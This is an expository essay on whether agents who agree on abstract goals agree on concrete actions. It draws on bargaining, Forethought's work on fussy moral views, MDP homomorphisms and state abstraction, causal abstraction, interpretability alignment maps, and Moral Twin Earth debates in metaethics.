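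### Compromise inside a cell

If the agents still rank the states inside a cell differently, they can look for a compromise. One option is to pick at random, which can be much better than settling on the middle state. Suppose both agents are as particular as the person in the flatworm example, so that *a*, *b* and *c* are worth 100, 10 and 9 to one and 9, 10 and 100 to the other. State *b* gives each of them 10, while a coin toss between *a* and *c* gives each of them 54.5 on average. The loser of the toss would be very unhappy with the result, though, so they would need a way to make sure both accept it.

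They could also bargain. One standard method, Nash bargaining, is to choose the option with the largest product of the agents' gains compared with having no deal. In the first model, if the agents end up in *y* without a deal, the products for *a*, *b* and *c* are 10 × 6 = 60, 8 × 8 = 64 and 6 × 10 = 60, so they choose *b*.

Now suppose that A is stronger, and that a fight would leave A with 7 and B with 3. State *a* gives each of them 3 more than the fight would, for a product of 9. State *b* gives A only 1 more and B 5 more, for a product of 5, and A would refuse *c*, which is worse for A than fighting. So they choose *a*. Their utilities and their map haven't changed, and both still prefer *x* to *y*, but A gets its favourite state because it is stronger. Ruthenis explained the flatworm example similarly, saying that the person ignores the flatworm's wishes because the person neither cares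 about it nor thinks it has much bargaining power.

Ruthenis also pointed out that the commenter had left out some options. For example, the person could leave the cubic mile around the flatworm as it is and have the rest of the universe. If that is worth 99 to the person and 10 to the flatworm, it is nearly perfect for both. He thought coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, might lead to something like this. Everyone would get their own safe garden and would only have to put up with knowing that other people's gardens exist.

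This works for people who mainly care about what happens near them, but it would not satisfy Ruthenis's pizza lover, who can't stand knowing that someone somewhere is eating seafood.

### Whether one view's best future is nearly worthless by another's

People's ideas of a good future might resemble Ruthenis's first model, in which even the worst member of *x* is fairly good for everyone, or the flatworm example. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value we could achieve. This is closer to the flatworm example.

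They measure the value of a future on a scale where human extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A "best feasible" future is one about as good as the best one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth at least 0.5. A moral view is *easygoing* if many futures are mostly-great by its standards, and *fussy* if few are.

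Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, at peace and in a restored natural world. Nearly everyone would call this a good future, but views can differ on how good it is. They give it illustrative values of 0.8 on two views that set an upper limit on how good a future can be, and 0.0001 on one that sets no limit.

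All three views rank the best feasible future first, the common-sense utopia second and extinction last. Given a choice between the common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, people who held the view without a limit would gamble, because they would value the gamble at 0.1 and the utopia at 0.0001. People who held either of the other views would refuse, because they would value the utopia at 0.8 and the gamble at 0.1. Their choices differ because they disagree about how much better one future is than another.

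Scale is one reason for such large differences. We could affect around 20 billion galaxies, so if twice as many happy lives are always twice as good, a future that fills only our galaxy is worth about one 20-billionth of what it could be. Another reason is disagreement about what makes a life go well. Some philosophers think only pleasant experience matters, and others think knowledge and friendship matter as well. At the moment both would recommend better health and education for most people. But a very advanced civilisation could build what the essay calls "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no autonomy or growth. Those who value only experience might consider this the best possible use of resources, while the others might consider it almost worthless. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has commented on the essay, thinks most forms of utilitarianism would require anyone with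 absolute power to bring about outcomes that are ruinous for nearly everyone now alive, for example by taking everything living things need and using it to produce more pleasure elsewhere.

Forethought's follow-up essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, applies this to the agreement we see today. Two groups with different values might both want to cure easily curable diseases first and end extreme poverty next. Eventually they would run out of shared priorities and face a choice where one option leads to a near-best future by the first group's values but rules one out by the second's.

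A toy model in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* shows how a future can be good in most ways and still lose most of its value. In the model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future in the top 0.1% is worth about 0.48, but one better than three quarters of all futures is worth only 0.034, about 7% as much. If all five factors are 0.9, the product is 0.59, but if one of them drops to 0.05, the product falls to 0.03. This result depends heavily on multiplying the factors, since their average would drop only from 0.9 to 0.73. Because the model assumes that the factors multiply, it can illustrate the claim but can't show that it is true.

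The more systematic argument is that even views with an upper limit on value are usually fussy. Suppose that one star system with a common-sense utopia is enough to get more than halfway to the limit on good, and that a view counts good and bad things separately, with the same limit for each. Then one star system's worth of bad things in an otherwise wonderful universe takes away more than half of the possible value. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit can be easygoing. But it implies that a future with a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of equally bad things and a single common-sense utopia is mostly great, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe.

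Shulman's objection to the essay is mainly about priorities. If the future's value depends on many factors all being right, then making it ten times better will still leave it far below the best, and there is more to gain in worlds where things tend to go right anyway. This doesn't imply that a wider range of futures would come close to the best.

People can disagree about which future is best without having to choose just one. Forethought gives an example in which most people are satisfied with a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as much happiness as possible. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets every other galaxy we can reach, both get nearly everything they want. So a future that is close to perfect for both groups may exist even if each group's best future is close to worthless to the other. The same resources can also sometimes serve two views at once,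 as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom create beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

The reply is much weaker when both groups want as much as possible of different things. If two equally powerful groups divide the universe, each gets half of what it wants, which is no better on average than a coin toss for the whole of it. To do better, they would need a use of resources that served both views, which is unlikely if each group has a very specific idea of the best use. A more general agreement can even make compromise harder. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is important but worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can probably each gain more from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with each other, because someone can worship either god and also protect a forest, but Annie and Bob agree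 that nobody can worship both gods at once. Threats could also destroy much of the gains from deals. If one group cares about animals and the other doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first gives it what it wants.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online forum Q&A, Moorhouse conceded that someone could coherently want only their own part of the world to be as they like it and the rest to contain nothing morally repugnant. Someone else might want things that others would lose little by providing, and so expect to get them by trade. He thought such views were harder to defend than they first appear but "not totally doomed". He also warned that measuring every future as a fraction of the best one can make a very good future sound empty. A common-sense utopia worth 0.0001 on some scale would still contain far more joy and freedom than the world does now.

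## How an abstract action picks out concrete ones

The commenter's third premise was that an abstract action guides an agent only through a map that connects it to concrete actions. Computer scientists have studied such maps for decades, because a program that plans a route or plays a game often faces too many states to consider one by one. They want to know when they can solve a coarse version of a problem and use the answer in the detailed version.

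### Homomorphisms between decision problems

The standard model of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a probability *P*(*m* | *l*, *a*) that taking action *a* in state *l* leads to state *m*, and a reward *R*(*l*, *a*), which is the reward the agent can expect from taking *a* in *l*. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy yields more total reward from any state.

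Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, set out when a smaller process is a faithful model of a larger one. Their *homomorphism* has two parts. The state map *f* is an abstraction map. The action map *g* assigns each concrete action to an abstract one, and it can depend on the state, so *g*(*l*, *a*) is the abstract action that *a* realises in state *l*. If *P*′ and *R*′ are the probabilities and rewards in the smaller process, the maps have to meet two conditions:

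- **Transitions:** *P*′(*h*′ | *f*(*l*), *g*(*l*, *a*)) = Σ *P*(*m* | *l*, *a*), with the sum taken over every *m* for which *f*(*m*) = *h*′.
- **Rewards:** *R*′(*f*(*l*), *g*(*l*, *a*)) = *R*(*l*, *a*).

All realisations of an abstract action in a cell must earn the same reward and have the same chance of leading to any given other cell.

Ravindran and Barto's example is a grid of squares symmetric about the diagonal from south-west to north-east. Squares A and B are mirror images of each other. Going east from A and going north from B both bring the agent one step closer to the goal, and lead to squares that also mirror each other. In the smaller process, A and B therefore become one state, {A, B}, where both moves count as "east". If the action map couldn't depend on the state, "east" would have to mean the same move in both squares, and no smaller version of this grid would exist.

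The small world with eight states works the same way. Suppose agent A earns 1 for every move that ends in states 1 to 4 and 0 for any other. Its state map has the cells "good" and "bad", and its action map classes each move as "stay" or "swap". "Go to state 3" is a way to stay if the world is in state 2, and a way to swap if it is in state 6. Both conditions hold, because every realisation of "swap" in a bad state is certain to lead to a good one and earns 1.

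### From an abstract policy to a concrete one

An abstract policy is a short list, such as "good: stay; bad: swap". To use it in state 6, A first needs *f* to find out that state 6 is bad. The listed action for a bad state is "swap", and A needs *g* to find out which moves from state 6 are swaps, namely going to 1, 2, 3 or 4.

But the list doesn't determine which of the four moves A makes. To get a single concrete policy, Ravindran and Barto gave all the realisations equal probability, according to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), so A would go to each of the four states a quarter of the time. Researchers call the result a *lifted* policy.

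Ravindran and Barto proved that if an abstract policy is optimal in the smaller process, the lifted policy is optimal in the larger one. This is because all realisations of an abstract action earn the same immediate reward and give the same chance of reaching each cell next. The same is true at every later step, so they all lead to the same expected total reward. No concrete action can beat the best abstract action, because every concrete action is a realisation of some abstract action.

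The proof requires both conditions. The transition condition fails for the map that sorts dinners into "edible" and "ruined" if a guest can wait until tomorrow. Fresh pizza will still be edible then, but fresh fish will have spoiled, so waiting has no single effect on an edible dinner. The reward condition fails in Ruthenis's model with the states *a* to *f*, because A assigns different utilities to the three members of *x*.

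Ravindran and Barto admit that the two conditions are so strict that they often allow no simplification, so they suggest looking for smaller problems inside the large one. In their example, an agent has to collect an object from each of five rooms and then reach a corridor. No smaller process is faithful to the whole task, but "get the object and leave the room" is much the same problem in every room, so one abstract version can cover all five.

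Another approach is to relax the conditions. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that exact abstractions don't help in an environment where no two situations are identical. They study merging states that are only similar. Ravindran and Barto do the same for their own framework in *Approximate Homomorphisms*. The bound of 2*d* on the loss from accepting any member of the best cell is a simple result of this kind.

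### Different rewards, different abstractions

Whether an abstraction is valid depends on who is using it because of the reward condition: a map can keep every difference one agent cares about and lose some that matter to another. The transition condition is the same for everyone because it concerns only how the world works.

Suppose that A earns 1 for reaching states 1 to 4, and B earns 1 for reaching states 3 to 6. A's map doesn't work for B. From state 1, going to 2 and going to 3 are both ways to "stay" on A's map, but B earns 0 from the first move and 1 from the second. The coarsest cells that work for both agents are these:

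| Cell | A's reward for reaching it | B's reward for reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 8 | 0 | 0 |

On this map, which has four cells instead of two, "go to the cell {3, 4}" is an optimal action for both agents from every state. Each of its realisations suits both equally well, so the agents can act on their agreement.

If B instead earns 1 for reaching states 5 to 8, B prefers the other cell, but A's map is also valid for B because B's rewards are the same throughout each cell.

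### Five kinds of state abstraction

An abstraction can be useful without preserving everything about the world. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five kinds of abstraction by how much they preserve, from most to least. These abstractions merge states but leave the actions unchanged. The "value" of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows some policy.

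| What the abstraction preserves | When it can merge two states | Is the best abstract policy always best concretely? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Each action earns the same reward and leads to each cell with the same probability | Yes |
| Values under every policy | Each action has the same value, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Yes |
| Values under the best policy | Each action has the same value if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
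| The best action and its value | The same action is best in both, and it has the same value | Yes |
| Only the best action | The same action is best in both | No |

Suppose one dinner gives a guest a reward of 10 at once, and another gives 4 for the starter and 6 for the dessert. If nobody can leave between the courses, staying is worth 10 at either dinner under any policy. An abstraction that preserves the whole model must still distinguish the two dinners, because the immediate reward for staying is 10 at the first and 4 at the second. If guests can leave after the starter, those who do get only 4 from the second dinner, so the two dinners have the same values only for guests who act optimally. And if leaving at the start is worth 2 at one dinner and 5 at the other, the dinners share only their best action, "stay", and its value of 10.

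For the pizza lover, fresh pizza and fresh fish have less in common than that. Staying is the best action for both if leaving is worth less than 4, but staying is worth 10 with pizza and only 4 with fish. Merging them as "edible" preserves which action is best but not how much it is worth, which is enough once the food is on the table but not for deciding where to eat. Suppose the pizza lover can go to a pizzeria or cook at home, and a meal at home is worth 8. In the abstract problem, going out leads to "edible", which is worth 7 if pizza and fish are treated as equally likely, so the pizza lover should cook at home. In the concrete problem, the pizzeria is worth 10, so the pizza lover should go out.

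The other four kinds rule out this mistake because they merge two states only if the best an agent can do from each is worth the same. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the term "optimal policy equivalence" for the guarantee that the best abstract policy is also best in the concrete problem. The pizza lover and the seafood lover have no such guarantee for "edible". Both will stay for any fresh dinner, but they can still disagree about which restaurant to book.

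### When agreement carries down

Two agents can rely on an abstract agreement if they meet these conditions:

1. They use the same state map.
2. They use the same action map, and the two maps together meet the transition condition.
3. For each agent, all the realisations of an abstract action in a cell earn the same reward.

The smaller process is then a faithful model of the problem for both agents. If an abstract policy is optimal for both, the lifted policy is also optimal for both, because Ravindran and Barto's theorem applies to each agent separately. Either agent can carry it out using whichever realisation is most convenient, and the other will have no reason to object. The agents can have different rewards, such as 1 for A and 50 for B in good states, as long as neither distinguishes between the members of a cell.

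These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Two agents whose maps differ may still happen to accept the same move, as A and B can with states 3 and 4. Two agents with a small spread in each cell will also lose little by trusting each other.

Now suppose A and B have the same rewards, state map and abstract problem, but different action maps. In state *l*, A classes the concrete action *a* as the abstract action α, and B classes it as β. An agent's classification is right only if *a* leads to each cell with the same probability as the abstract action does, and earns the same reward. Since *a* has only one set of effects and one reward, at least one agent is mistaken about what *a* does if α and β differ in either respect. They can settle the disagreement by trying *a*.

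The exception is when two abstract actions have identical effects and rewards. If "order by phone" and "order online" bring the same pizza at the same price, A and B can classify a restaurant's new voice-ordering app differently and both be right, and it makes no difference whose classification is used.

People sometimes agree about an action's effects but argue about what to call it, for example whether a white lie is dishonest. But if one of them objects to dishonesty for its own sake, the two assign different rewards to the same concrete action, so they differ in more than the action map. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the state map and the translation of actions as separate components of a homomorphism, which makes it easier to see which component two agents disagree about.

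Whether a move counts as the commenter's "swap from bad to good" depends only on which states are good and where the move leads. Two agents who disagree about which moves are swaps must therefore disagree about the facts or about which states are good, not just about names.

### Interventions at two levels

Causal models raise the same question about a different kind of abstract action. A *causal model* is a set of variables with rules for how some of them affect others, and an *intervention* sets a variable from outside, as a doctor does by prescribing a drug. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues asked in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) when a detailed causal model and a coarse one are consistent descriptions of one system. They proposed that there should be an *exact transformation* between them. This consists of a map τ from low-level values to high-level values and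 a map ω from low-level interventions to high-level ones, such that for every low-level intervention *i* that they allow,

τ(outcome of the detailed model under *i*) = outcome of the coarse model under ω(*i*).

Intervening in the detailed model and then describing the result coarsely must give the same answer as describing the intervention coarsely and then using the coarse model. When outcomes are uncertain, both methods must give the same probabilities.

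Rubenstein and colleagues gave no criterion for choosing among a model's possible exact transformations. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern narrowed the choice in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) with a series of stricter definitions. In one of them, τ determines ω, so the modeller no longer supplies ω separately. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if the detailed states it allows translate into exactly the coarse states that the high-level intervention allows. Many low-level interventions therefore have no high-level counterpart. A still stricter definition, *constructive abstraction*, also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. Exactness alone doesn't supply these groups. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all corresponding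 interventions without anyone knowing where the detailed model represents each high-level variable.

### Raising total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give an example of a high-level intervention with no definite effect. Researchers notice that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. They don't know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and the other kind, HDL, prevents it. Total cholesterol is low if both kinds are low, medium if exactly one is high, and high if both are. Spirtes and Scheines made up the probabilities of heart disease below, and the shares of the population follow from their assumptions that 20% of people have high HDL and 40%, independently, have high LDL.

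| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Suppose a patient has low HDL and low LDL, and a doctor wants to know what would happen if the patient's total cholesterol rose to medium. Raising HDL would cut the patient's risk of heart disease from 40% to 10%, while raising LDL would double it to 80%. "Raise total cholesterol to medium" therefore has no definite effect on heart disease unless the doctor specifies which kind to raise. A survey that measured only totals would find heart disease in 40% of people with a low total and in about 61% of people with a medium one, because most of the latter have high LDL. Someone who saw only those figures would naturally conclude that raising the total is harmful.

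Spirtes and Scheines consider several answers to the doctor's question. The most informative is to give the whole range of possible risks, 10% or 80%. One could also assign a probability to each way of raising the total and take an average, or just answer "can't tell". It would be misleading to give one number as if it were the only possibility, but a randomised trial would do this. If everyone in the trial took a drug that raised HDL, the trial would find a risk of 10%, and doctors could not tell from the results that another drug with the same effect on the total could carry a risk of 80%.

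Agents with the same values can agree on an abstract action and still choose concrete actions with opposite effects. Suppose two doctors both want to prevent heart disease and agree that a patient with high total cholesterol should get it down to medium. They mean the same thing by "medium", and each does what they agreed to do. But one prescribes a drug that lowers LDL, which cuts the patient's risk from 30% to 10%, and the other prescribes a drug that lowers HDL, which raises the risk to 80%.

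In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 10% if the total is low, 30% if it is medium and 80% if it is high. Now "set the total to medium" has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another illness in the example, which 90% of people with high HDL get and only 20% of people with low HDL. A patient who worries only about heart disease can leave the choice of drug to the doctor, but a patient who worries about both illnesses can't. Whether the intervention is precise enough depends on which outcomes the patient cares about, just as whether an abstraction meets the reward condition depends on the agent.

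### If the map can be anything

Total cholesterol has a fixed definition, so the only open question was how to change it. Often the map between the concrete and abstract descriptions is also undecided. For example, people who want to know what algorithm a neural network has learned must first decide which of its internal states correspond to which steps of the algorithm.

Since the 1960s, philosophers of mind and computation have debated a similar question about when a physical system carries out a computation. On an early view, it does so if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions match. Critics objected that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers responded that the system must also have parts whose causal relations match those in the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025)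 uses causal abstraction to make that requirement precise.

In one of their examples, an algorithm checks whether its first two inputs are equal, whether its last two are equal, and then whether those two answers match. A small network does the same thing, using two units together to represent the first answer. With inputs of 0 or 1, both units are at 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and otherwise one is at 1 and the other at 0. So there are two ways to set the answer to "not equal", but they have the same effect because the rest of the network treats the two units alike. This abstract intervention therefore has a definite effect, unlike "set total cholesterol to medium".

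In larger networks, single units seldom correspond to steps in an algorithm. Researchers therefore look for the steps among new variables, which they compute from each layer's activity using a reversible function called an *alignment map*. To test a map, they run the network on two inputs, copy the variables for one step from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The share of outputs that match the algorithm's is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

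Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No layer of the network loses the information about which input it received.
- Some activity in each layer can produce any given output.
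- The network is large enough to match up with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

Given these, *every* algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network. Roughly, the activity in each layer identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It records what the algorithm would output in each case and picks activity that makes the network output the same. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, because building such a map requires perfect knowledge of both the network and the algorithm.

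They also tested whether ordinary training finds such maps. One task was a version of the equality check above with longer inputs. With linear maps that can only rotate or reflect the layer's activity, accuracy for two of the three algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found. With flexible non-linear maps, accuracy didn't drop. The most flexible maps reached over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy for the third algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the non-linear maps weren't powerful enough.

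The other task used language models from the Pythia family. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends just as Kristi gives something to someone, so the model should continue with "Juana". Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned to do this. The researchers could still align an algorithm for the task with the two smaller models. With random weights, the alignment was perfect for models of every size. For the largest model, a powerful map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

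### What limits on the map restore

Sutter and colleagues' results suggest two kinds of limit, one of which is to allow only simple maps. In the task with names, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress and was nearly perfect only at the end of training, so it did reveal something about the model. But linear maps are the right choice only if the network represents its concepts linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks don't always do so. A researcher who allows non-linear maps has no principled limit on their complexity. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues think researchers have to resolve it case by case.

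The other limit is to require that the map work in new cases. The flexible maps did badly when the test used names that weren't in training, because a lookup table can't help with a name it doesn't contain. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that it is most useful to discuss what a system computes in the context of generalisation and prediction. However, how strict this test is depends on how much the new cases differ from those in training. The flexible maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

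Probes are small programs trained to read some property off a network's activity. Like maps, they can succeed through their own power. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes a principle for choosing among them. Rotating, stretching or shifting the activity doesn't change what the network represents, so it shouldn't change what a given family of probes can find. This principle would allow some non-linear probes but not all.

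Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, find that even a linear map can make a model seem to use a variable it ignores. They imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" to agree with the subject, then add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on the output. A linear map can combine this idle neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Copying the combined variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", so the model appears to choose verbs by gender. In experiments with trained models, they found such false features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a map to be faithful.

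A faces the same difficulty in working out what B means by "good". If B's map could be any of the 254 in the small world, A could learn B's verdict on seven of the states and still know nothing about the eighth, unless those seven verdicts were all the same. If A knew that B's good states formed an unbroken run, only 35 maps would be possible, and learning that 3 and 6 are good would settle that 4 and 5 are too. But if A assumes an unbroken run and B actually likes even numbers, A will learn that 2 and 4 are good and wrongly conclude that 3 is good too.

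## What fixes which states a word like "good" applies to

A can be right or wrong about B's map only if something determines which states B's word "good" applies to. The *extension* of a word is everything it applies to, so in the small world the extension of B's "good" is B's good cell. Philosophers have long argued about what determines the extensions of moral words. Much of the argument concerns cases like those in the commenter's fourth premise, where two groups use "good" to guide their actions in the same way but apply it to different things.

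### Hare's missionary

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare described such a case in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals with a book that translates one of their words as "good". He and the islanders both use the word to commend people, but he commends the meek and they commend fierce warriors who have taken many scalps. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject the story's stereotypes but discuss it because it has been influential. They note that many people have the intuition that the missionary and the islanders really disagree.

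According to David Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Hare argued that people can disagree only if they mean the same thing by their words. Suppose "good" mainly described people, so that it meant something like "gentle" to a missionary and "fierce" to the islanders he meets. He could then call a gentle man good, and they could deny it, without contradicting each other. Since they do contradict each other, Hare concluded that "good" is used mainly to commend things and only secondarily to describe them.

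If Hare is right, two groups can share the meaning of "good" but apply the word to different things. For example, the missionary and the islanders could agree to reward good people but never reward the same person.

However, the argument moves too quickly from different uses to different meanings. In a similar example from Hare's later work, one culture thinks it is wrong not to fight for one's country and another thinks it is wrong to fight. Matti Eklund, in *Alternative Normative Concepts* (2012), replies that people can apply any descriptive word to different things just because their beliefs differ. Two doctors may disagree about which patients are infected and still mean the same thing by "infected". Refuting a descriptive theory of "good" requires a case where the theory itself implies that two groups mean different things by the word.

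### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons constructed such a case in 1991 to argue against a form of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts largely independent of what people think. Naturalist realists add that these facts belong to the natural world that science studies.

One of these realists, Richard Boyd, proposed that "good" gets its extension in the way "water" does. People's word for water referred to H₂O long before they knew any chemistry. Horgan and Timmons's *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996) quotes Boyd's theory that a word refers to a kind of thing if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include rough ways of recognising examples and a habit of deferring to experts. Boyd says the kind then "regulates" the use of the word. Two people with very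 different moral views can therefore both be talking about goodness, just as two physicists with very different theories can both be talking about electrons.

In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is a different substance, XYZ. The word "water" refers to XYZ there, so an Earthling who says "this isn't water" and a local who says "this is water" can both be right.

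On Horgan and Timmons's *Moral* Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" to decide what to do, as we do. But on Earth, a consequentialist theory, which judges actions by their results, describes the property that regulates these words. On Moral Twin Earth, the property fits a deontological theory, on which some actions are wrong even when their results are best. Boyd's theory implies that the two planets' words refer to different things and that their inhabitants can't contradict each other about what is right. Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly false, because if the two peoples met, they would translate each other's moral words as their own and argue about what is right.

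Horgan and Timmons suspect that similar cases already exist on Earth. Putnam described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought all government spending on welfare was wrong, even on schooling for children whose families could not afford it. Putnam thought Nozick gave property rights too much weight, and Nozick thought Putnam was paternalistic. Both had considered the question carefully. Horgan and Timmons find it more plausible that the two had different moral standards than that further thought would have led them to agree.

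A realist could try to avoid the problem by basing the meaning of moral words only on platitudes that nearly everyone accepts, such as "right acts express equal concern and respect". Then both planets would mean the same thing by "right". But Horgan and Timmons point out that such platitudes are compatible with many different extensions, so they don't determine which acts "right" applies to. If the realist adds enough detail to single out one extension, the meaning no longer fits how the other planet uses the word.

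### Replies from moral realists

Boyd considered a historical version of the problem. In the sixteenth century many people believed in the divine right of kings, so it might seem that the well-being of kings and aristocrats, rather than of people in general, regulated the word "right". Boyd answered that human well-being regulated moral words even then. Eklund grants that this may be so, but notes that it doesn't show that different properties *couldn't* regulate two communities' words. If Boyd is right, human beings' moral words share an extension as a matter of historical luck.

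Merli objects that Moral Twin Earth doesn't explain how the two planets' words came to refer to different things. If people on both planets had the same moral practices, they would eventually reach the same moral theory, so they must differ in how they argue or what they already believe. Horgan and Timmons also need the two planets to reach different theories that remain stable however much people reflect on them. Merli suspects that few such theories exist, because views that mix consequentialist and deontological ideas tend to fail under scrutiny. People who start with very different views might therefore end with the same theory.

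Merli thinks that if they did end with different theories, we should distrust our intuition that the two planets mean the same thing by "right". Our better-informed selves would already have considered and rejected the other planet's theory, and would probably say that its inhabitants were talking about something else. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, likewise holds that the moral theory we would finally reach helps determine what moral words refer to.

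Other philosophers reject Hare's assumption that disagreement requires shared meaning. Elliott and Isserow argue in *Moral Kombat* that disagreements between communities create no special problem for at least one kind of naturalism. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that many moral disputes are "metalinguistic negotiations", in which people use a word differently because each wants others to adopt their standard for it. For example, two cooks may know exactly what is in a dish with no cheese and still argue about whether it is "really" a pizza, because they disagree about what the restaurant should sell under that name.

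This answers Horgan and Timmons, but it concedes the fourth premise. If the inhabitants of the two planets are negotiating over which standard to adopt, they don't yet share one. Only the kind of convergence Merli expects would give them a shared standard.

Christopher Freiman, in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (2014), treats "good" as an adjective whose application depends on the noun that follows it, as "big" does in "big mouse". On this view, to be morally good is to be a good human being. This could give the missionary and the islanders a shared standard, since they are all human, but it is less promising for agents that are not human.

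### Whether the role of "good" can fix its extension

Eklund asks what would follow if two communities used words with the same *normative role* (the same part in deciding what to do) but different extensions. Suppose another community uses "ought*" as we use "ought", but "ought" applies to the acts a deontological theory requires and "ought*" to those a consequentialist theory requires. The other community is about to sacrifice a child for the greater good, and we tell them they ought not to do it. They agree, but add that they ought* to do it. Both sides have said only true things, but we may still feel that the other community has missed something.

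Suppose another community's word for "right" applies to different actions than ours does. If we ask which action is *really* right, we are using our own word, which settles the question in our favour, and they can do the same with theirs. Eklund thinks this leaves two uncomfortable options. Perhaps there is a further question about whose words should guide action, but nobody can express it. Or there is no further question, in which case it is hard to see why what we ought to do matters more than what we ought* to do, where "ought*" is the other community's counterpart of "ought". The review of his book *Choosing Normative Concepts* describes a related case, Bad Guy, whose terrible actions fit his community's normative concepts perfectly.

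The problem would disappear if a word's normative role fixed what it applies to. Eklund gives Ralph Wedgwood's theory as an example of a view on which it does. On this theory, anyone who accepts that one option is better for them, all things considered, thereby commits to preferring it. "Better" then refers to whatever relation makes such preferences correct, and a preference is correct if it accords with the goal of practical reasoning. Every community that uses a word in this way refers to the same relation, even if its members are badly mistaken about which options are better. But Wedgwood's rule leaves the goal unspecified, and if practical reasoning has no goal, the word may refer to nothing.

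In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Eklund argues that an "ardent" realist, who thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting, needs at least some possible concepts of this kind. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, replies that accepting such a theory does nothing to secure ardent realism. Lau, also responding to Eklund, suggests that a realist could accept that our concepts are privileged without explaining why, or accept that what one ought to do depends on one's perspective. The second option would let A and B keep their own maps.

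Eklund also considers communities whose words differ only slightly. Some actions would then be "right" in every community's sense, some in only a few and some in none, and people could safely do those that are right in every sense. For example, if A counts states 1 to 4 as good and B counts states 3 to 6, both count 3 and 4 as good. But someone who relies on this overlap no longer treats their own sense of "right" as decisive, because they give less weight to an action that is right only in that sense.

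### One concept or several

Philosophers often say that people in such disputes share a *concept* but have different *conceptions* of it. W. B. Gallie introduced "essentially contested concepts" in 1956. His example was a championship that goes to whichever team plays best, where the teams have different styles and there is no agreed way to compare them. Each team's supporters say theirs are the true champions. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), noted that justice always involves treating like cases alike, but that people disagree about which likenesses matter. John Rawls built on this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that people with opposing conceptions of justice can all agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons, because each decides which distinctions count as arbitrary.

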